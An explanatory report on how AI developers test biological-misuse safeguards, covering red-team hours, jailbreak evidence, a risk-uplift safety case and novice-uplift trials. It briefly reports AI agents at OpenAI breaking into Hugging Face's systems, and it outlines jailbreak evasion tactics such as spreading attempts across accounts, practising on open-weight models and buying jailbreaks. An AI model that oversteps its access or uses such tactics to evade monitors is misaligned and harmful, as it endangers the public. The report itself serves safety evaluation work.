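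A failed search also provides little evidence about methods that nobody on the team would have tried. An attacker may have a new idea, or a tool that did not exist during the test. For example, Anthropic's bounty participants might never have found the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found with automated tools, even if they had spent more hours searching.

Changes to the system also weaken the evidence. Suppose testers spend 60 hours on one version and 20 on a corrected one without finding a jailbreak in either. If the correction is small, most of the 80 hours probably still count. If the developer has redesigned the monitors, perhaps only the last 20 do, and the result then supports only the claim that finding a jailbreak takes at least about seven hours on average.

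### A week and a summer on GPT-5

FAR.AI tested GPT-5 for one week and found no usable attack that got past every layer of safeguards. UK AISI, which worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until the model's release in August, did find one. Unless the two teams tested significantly different versions, a competent team spent a week testing and missed a serious weakness.

UK AISI may have succeeded for reasons other than having more time. Its testers had privileged access, while OpenAI says only that FAR.AI worked through the API. UK AISI had also been attacking the same monitors before GPT-5 came out, so it could apply what it had learned. Luck may also have played a part. If GPT-5 took 100 hours to break on average, a team would fail to break it in 80 hours almost half the time, even with the same access as UK AISI.

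OpenAI could have separated the effects of access and testing time by giving a team either UK AISI's access for a week or FAR.AI's access for three months. It has not reported doing either, and nobody has published how many hours UK AISI spent or how many people took part.

OpenAI also refers to more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards, without breaking the total down by team, version or result. If one team had spent all that time attacking the finished system without success, the formula would support an average of more than 1,600 hours to find a successful attack. Without the breakdown, readers cannot tell how much of the total applies to the released product.

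### How much time testers get

The table lists the time that developers and researchers reported for outside tests in 2025 and 2026. It includes two tests with other aims because few accounts of biological safeguard tests give figures.

| Test | Subject | Calendar time | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI on ChatGPT agent | Biological safeguards | Two weeks | 40 |
| FAR.AI on GPT-5 | Biological safeguards | One week | 80 |
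| Contracted biologists on GPT-5 | Biological safeguards | Ten days | About 380 |
| UK AISI with OpenAI | Biological safeguards | May to August 2025 | Not published |
| METR on GPT-5 | Risks from autonomous behaviour | Three weeks | Not published |
| Apollo Research and UK AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evaluation before release | Less than a week | Not published |
| Expert red-teamers on GPT-5.5 | Biological safeguards | Not published | Not published |
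| Four private groups on GPT-5.6 | Biological and cyber safeguards | More than a month | Not published |

Calendar time is a poor guide to effort. FAR.AI had twice as long to test ChatGPT agent as GPT-5 but worked half as many hours on it. The four groups that tested GPT-5.6 had the longest period of any private testers in the table, but without knowing how many hours they worked, nobody can calculate how strong the evidence from a failed search would have been.

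The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They found that outside evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks for testing, despite some recent improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly reports that pre-release access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. Both describe outside evaluation in general. In a few days, evaluators can do little more than run the tests they already have. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, correct faults in their methods and repeat doubtful results.

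METR complained that it got access to GPT-5 too late. It found no serious risk in its three weeks with the model. But if it had, the best time to act would already have passed, because the dangers it was studying could arise before release, from OpenAI's own use of the model or from theft of the weights. The complaint applies only partly to biological misuse. Someone who wants help from ChatGPT has to wait for the release, so a test shortly before then can still prevent harm. The test would come too late if a thief had already copied the weights, because the thief could run the model without OpenAI's monitors.

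The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to setting a minimum testing time. Developers that sign it must give evaluation teams, including independent ones, enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Because this is only an example, a developer could argue that a team that has already developed its methods needs less time.

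Even 20 business days may be too short, depending on the size of the team. One person working eight hours a day would put in 160 hours, and if that search failed, it would support an average time to success of more than 53 hours. A team of four would put in 640 hours, which would support an average of more than 210. The Code calls for adequate staffing but does not specify a number of people.

### Differences between the tested and the released system

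Testers who start early often work on an unfinished system. In the campaign that compared GPT-5 with o3, red-teamers did some of their testing on earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its development, and OpenAI's monitoring system was still a prototype. Testing early gives developers more time to fix problems, but the results are less informative about the product that customers will use.

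Developers also assume that some results carry over from one system to another. OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitors for GPT-5 without retesting them. The monitors were unchanged, but a new model may phrase dangerous material in ways that the old tests did not cover. OpenAI also did not repeat its general safety evaluations for GPT-5's "pro" setting, which uses more computing power for each answer, because it considered the results for the ordinary setting a good substitute. Both decisions may well have been right, but they rest on judgement rather than on tests of the released configurations.

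Late changes can leave no time for another test. With GPT-5.5, a fault in the version OpenAI supplied prevented UK AISI from verifying the final cyber safeguards. OpenAI could have delayed the release until the institute had tested a corrected version, though such a delay also keeps the model from legitimate users.

A test can also leave out parts of the product. FAR.AI and the contracted biologists reached GPT-5 through the API, so they could not have found a fault that existed only in the ChatGPT app. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its private testers a special connection that imitated the finished product's behaviour. Similarly, under the EU Code, evaluations of what a model can do must reflect the tools and products that the developer plans to combine with it.

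Account enforcement is especially hard to test before release. Reviewers of the public product must find a few dangerous users among a very large number of harmless ones. In a test, most of the traffic may come from red-teamers, so catching them is much easier.

Testing before release also does not guarantee that weaknesses will be fixed by launch, because testers may find them when the developer is no longer willing to change the launch date. OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had finished repairing weaknesses that UK AISI and FAR.AI had found.

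### Continuing access

OpenAI argues that ongoing work with outside testers can be deeper and more valuable than a single test before a launch, and it did not tie UK AISI's work in 2025 to one product. Ongoing work lets testers pursue leads that they would otherwise have to drop at a deadline. With another month, for instance, FAR.AI might have developed its end-to-end attack on GPT-5 into one that preserved the quality of the answers.

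Testing takes up engineers' time with regular meetings and special configurations. Confidentiality is another concern, because evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another, as Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors point out.

Continuing access also makes results harder to compare. If the same team breaks one release in 40 hours and the next in 20, the safeguards may have weakened, or the team may have got better at attacking them. The team may also keep overlooking the same kind of attack. A developer could address both problems by adding a new team for each release and keeping an old version available for comparison, but it would have to pay for the time the new team spends learning the system.

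Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, favour continuous assessment by evaluators who work inside the company. They want detailed public reports at least every three months, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Until continuous assessment is possible, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length. Their recommendations concern the risks of developers' own use of AI, but evaluators with continuing access could also check whether a repaired biological safeguard still works after the next update.

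Early trials of this approach were short. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock, Williams and their co-authors acknowledge that assessments can take staff away from other work, and suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden.

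### Safety margins

A developer can also allow for progress by requiring a better result than it needs at release. METR did something similar when it assessed GPT-5. It expected its conclusions to hold for later models as long as they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3.

For safeguards, a margin would mean requiring more hours. Suppose a developer wants finding a jailbreak to take more than 100 hours on average for the next year, and expects better tools to halve the time attackers need. It then has to show an average of more than 200 hours at release, which takes about 600 hours of searching without finding a jailbreak. Many good systems would fail this test, because a system would need a true average of about 870 hours to pass even half the time.

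A developer whose system failed would have to delay the release, block more legitimate biology or accept a smaller margin. It would also have little evidence for choosing the margin, because nobody has measured how quickly attacks on biological safeguards improve. The EU Code requires developers to consider how likely their safeguards are to become more or less effective, but does not set a margin.

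### Testing after release

After release, testers can attack the real product with all its features and final settings. OpenAI promised that outside testing of GPT-5.6 would continue after the launch. The EU Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to keep assessing a model throughout its life. They must monitor it after release and run lighter evaluations at chosen points, such as after a set time or when more people get access. These lighter evaluations need not meet the Code's standards for full ones, so a developer could run them without outside evaluators and in less than 20 business days.

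The main drawback is that attackers can use the product while testers are still searching for jailbreaks. If a system takes 200 hours to break on average, a team working a total of 40 hours a week will need an average of five weeks to find a jailbreak, and engineers will need more time to fix it. During those weeks, the developer has to rely on its monitors and account enforcement to catch anyone who finds the same method first.

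Independent testers also face limits on how many questions they can ask. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors warn that these limits may leave testers with too little data for statistically reliable results. Testers may also lose their accounts. A developer could exempt registered testers from both restrictions, but their results would then be weaker evidence of how long an ordinary user could continue an attack.

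## From hours of effort to the risk of biological harm

Raising the time an expert needs to jailbreak a system from ten minutes to seven hours delays an equally skilled attacker by less than a working day. A biological weapons project might take months, so the delay alone would hardly matter. The added time matters more if the attacker is a novice who needs far longer than an expert, if the developer bans people who try, or if each jailbreak soon stops working. A developer has to combine these effects to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough.

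### The safety case

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe one way to estimate risk from hours of effort. They imagine a developer whose AI model could give real help with a weapon without safeguards. The developer must show that, with safeguards, the model adds less harm than a threshold fixed in advance, such as a number of expected deaths per year. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and only attempts that last more than two weeks count.

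The developer begins by measuring how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Specialists in the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, which they keep from the engineers who build the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the protected system. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent, then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. For the estimate to be cautious, the red-teamers must be more skilled on average than the novices they represent, and they should own no shares in the company.

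An "uplift model", which is a set of equations and not an AI system, then converts effort into harm. It estimates the expected harm in a year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage a successful attempt causes. The function f(t) describes how long attackers persist before giving up, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral averages that chance over patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without its AI model and again for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

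The red-team results enter through p(t). Suppose an attacker using an unprotected model would make Q requests per hour of work on the project, so that r requests take r/Q hours. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) hours, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) hours later. Some attackers will have given up by then.

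Finally, the developer compares the added risk with the threshold and releases the model only if the risk is lower. After release, red-teamers keep looking for new attacks, including on social media and black markets, and the developer recalculates the risk as they find them. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

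### One run with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten people a year make a serious attempt, each gives up after 500 hours, and a success kills 1,000 people. Assume also that a 500-hour attempt has a 0.5% chance of success without the AI model and a 2.5% chance with an unprotected model, and that both chances grow in proportion to the hours worked. Expected deaths are then 10 × 1,000 × 0.005 = 50 a year without the model and 250 with it, so the unprotected model adds 200 a year.

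Suppose also that the attacker needs one answer for every ten hours of work, or 50 answers in all. The table shows what happens when evading the safeguards takes up some of the 500 hours.

| Time needed for a jailbreak | Hours left for the project | Deaths added per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguards) | 500 | 200 |
| 10 minutes, once | 499.8 | 199.9 |
| 7 hours, once | 493 | 196.5 |
| 70 hours, once | 430 | 165 |
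| 7 hours, again after every three answers | 405 | 153 |
| 70 hours, again after every three answers | 150 | 25 |

If the developer's threshold is 50 added deaths a year, only the last system passes. Increasing the time needed to find a universal jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours reduces the added harm by less than 2%, regardless of the number of attempts or the damage from each success. An attacker spends that time only once and can then use the jailbreak for the whole project.

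Needing seven hours to find a jailbreak hinders an attacker more if the work has to be repeated. How long a jailbreak keeps working can therefore matter more than how long it takes to find. The attacker has to repeat the work only if the developer learns of the jailbreak. If a private jailbreak gets past every monitor and nobody reports it, the figures for finding a jailbreak once apply.

### The assumptions that matter most

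Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose inputs that make the overall estimate cautious. One is that attackers need only a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from asking for more. Someone with a working jailbreak might instead ask all 50 questions in an afternoon and save the answers. Fixing the weakness the next day would then achieve little, and the added harm would return to 196.5 deaths, or 165 if the jailbreak took 70 hours. However, a novice can't know in advance which experiments will fail or what help they will need, which works in the developer's favour. Anthropic left open the same question of how much follow-up help an attacker would need when it assumed persistent misuse.

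The uplift model also keeps the number of attempts fixed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that successful biological attacks have been very rare and that people with the motive seldom have the skill. It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who fears that easy access to a powerful AI could give malicious people the ability they lack. If that prospect also encouraged more of them to try, and attempts rose from ten to 20 a year, the strongest system in the example would add 100 deaths a year instead of 25 and would fail the test.

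Nobody has good data on either the number of attempts or the damage from a successful one. If both estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by a factor of 100, far more than the difference between the best and worst systems in the table. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, useful mainly because a rough model is generally better than none. They also warn that a developer who chooses cautious values for every input may raise false alarms and restrict useful products needlessly. The calculation is more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards than for deciding whether either is safe enough.

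Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still had to carry out a long project after getting the jailbreak. This left time for a repair within one month. The paper leaves to later work the problem of harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

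### What a ban adds

Red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the accounts open during the main test, telling the red-teamers when they would have lost one, and adding a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get past the developer's identity checks and open new accounts. Experts estimate the time needed for methods that would be illegal for the team to try.

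The penalty can be much larger than the time spent on the attack itself. In the example, the 70-hour jailbreak could consist of seven hours of work and seven bans that each add nine hours. An attack that takes little time in a test with bans switched off could therefore take an outsider much longer. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate this difference for the jailbreaks UK AISI found, because the calculation requires the unpublished number of flags and an estimate of how long a banned user needs to get a new account.

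The effect of bans depends on how hard it is for an attacker to open a new account. If it takes ten minutes, seven bans add little more than an hour, and the jailbreak takes about eight hours instead of 70. Even if the developer patched the jailbreak after every three answers, the system would then add almost 150 deaths a year instead of 25. An attacker with several accounts could also spread the failed attempts among them, so that no single account looked very suspicious. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer checks users' identities, which makes both tactics harder.

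Attackers can avoid many of the flags by developing their method on an open-weight model, or on another company's product with weaker monitoring, and turning to the intended target only when the method works. Methods sometimes carry over, as they did from o3 to ChatGPT agent. They may still need adjusting, because the target's monitors differ from those the attacker practised against, and each adjustment gives the target's developer a chance to notice.

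For someone who buys a finished jailbreak, what matters is the price. If an expert charged $200 an hour, seven hours of work would cost $1,400 and 70 hours would cost $14,000, both less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. The buyer would have to find a seller who was willing to help or didn't ask about the purpose, but one seller could supply many buyers.

Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer pay rewards for reported jailbreaks and buy them on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. The developer would then train its monitors on the jailbreaks it had bought, with updates every 24 hours. This could shorten the time that a widely sold jailbreak keeps working. It would help less against jailbreaks sold privately, and a seller could supply other customers before selling to the developer.

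Bans may also deter people, an effect the uplift model leaves out because it includes only lost time. A developer that has verified a user's identity can report the user to the police, and an attacker who fears arrest may give up long before running out of time. Deterrence would be weakest for attackers using stolen identities, who may also be among the most determined.

### Whether AI models help novices

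The uplift model needs an estimate of how much an unprotected AI model improves a novice's chance of success. The example assumed a fivefold improvement. Study results so far vary widely, depending largely on whether participants worked at a computer or in a laboratory.

UK AISI asked people without relevant expertise to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used advanced AI models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the AI group was not necessarily 4.7 times as likely to succeed. UK AISI does not give the success rates alongside the ratio. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, which is 3.4 times the rate. If half had succeeded, about 82% of the AI group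 would have, or 1.6 times the rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* nevertheless reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely".

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similarly large effect on computer-based work. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. A novice may therefore get considerable help without a jailbreak, though this does not show that the safeguards failed, since developers allow much dual-use biology.

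The largest laboratory trial gave a much less worrying result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represented building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

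The difference was not significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, instead of claiming that there is no effect. It gives a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that would cause concern.

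Hong and colleagues' other results point to a modest benefit. When they combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a fivefold effect unlikely but is compatible with a doubling. The researchers chose this combined analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

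The computer-based and laboratory tests measure different parts of the work, so their results are compatible. A person can write feasible instructions with an AI model and still lack the skill to follow them, or fail to notice that one step is wrong. In the trial, AI users requested materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

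Novices also fail to make full use of the models. Hindustan Times reports that novices using AI scored 28% on a test of practical virology problems, above the 22% average for leading experts, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. In the laboratory trial, four in ten AI users never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. UK AISI reports that the people who interacted most with the model in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no clear relation between use and success on the one task where they could test it. More practice with AI might help future novices, but the evidence conflicts.

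A later analysis suggests that better models could also help novices succeed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND, a US research organisation, examined the participants' conversations with the models. The mid-2025 models had frequently given incorrect advice, so inexperience in the laboratory was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The researchers did not repeat the trial, so they could not show that novices would now succeed more often. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results.

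Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. One result of the trial supports them. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the trial's researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, even though they did not have to set up a laboratory or acquire materials.

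Expert predictions are not a reliable substitute for such trials. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, before the results came out. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Both were too high, and so was the predicted benefit of AI. The uplift model relies on the same kind of expert judgement for most of its inputs.

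The choice of study can decide whether a system passes. If the trial's estimate of 1.4 replaced the fivefold improvement in the worked example, even an unprotected model would add only about 20 deaths a year, under the threshold of 50. At the upper end of the trial's interval, it would add 81 and fail. A developer would need more evidence to justify using either figure, because the trial measured single tasks, used models that are now out of date, and did not cover people with scientific training. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the trial, calls for researchers to start piloting studies of how much AI helps experts.

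### Open-weight models and the time safeguards buy

An attacker who can download an equally capable model and cheaply remove its refusals has no reason to spend seven hours, or even ten minutes, bypassing the safeguards on a protected one. Critics conclude that strong safeguards on commercial models are pointless. UK AISI accepts much of the premise. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, which makes it steadily harder to ensure that every such model has good safeguards.

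UK AISI replies that safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay misuse. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", meaning the time between defenders learning of or anticipating a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice. In the worked example, if an equally capable open model appeared six months after the protected one, the strongest safeguards would reduce the added harm from 200 deaths a year to 25 during those months, preventing about 88 deaths. Afterwards they would prevent very few, because attackers would use the open model.

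In December 2025, UK AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on external data. If the same gap applied to biology, open models would have matched Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its stricter protections, between September 2025 and January 2026. The period in which safeguards could limit access to that level of ability may therefore already be over. The general gap is only a rough guide, since an open model could match a closed one on most tasks and still be weaker in biology, or the reverse. Newer closed models are more capable, and each advance that matters for biological misuse starts a new period in which safeguards can help.

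Open models also complicate the safety case. Clymer and colleagues measure how much risk a model adds compared with a world without it. If that world already contains an equally capable open model, a company's model adds almost no risk by this measure, even with no safeguards. Yet the total risk has grown. A developer could then pass its own test by pointing to a competitor's release. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit total risk or require safeguards regardless of what else was available.

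The buffer is valuable only if defenders use it to build protections that also work against people with open models. In the uplift model, such protections lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it causes. For example, vaccines and early outbreak detection could reduce the damage, and halving the damage would halve every figure in the table. RAND recommends screening orders for the ingredients of a weapon as well as restricting access to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The article also describes the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the lab's purpose is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

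A buffer of four to eight months is short for work of this kind, and even for finding out how dangerous a model is. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended. By then, open models may already have caught up with some of the models tested. GovAI recommends running such trials every six months and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them.
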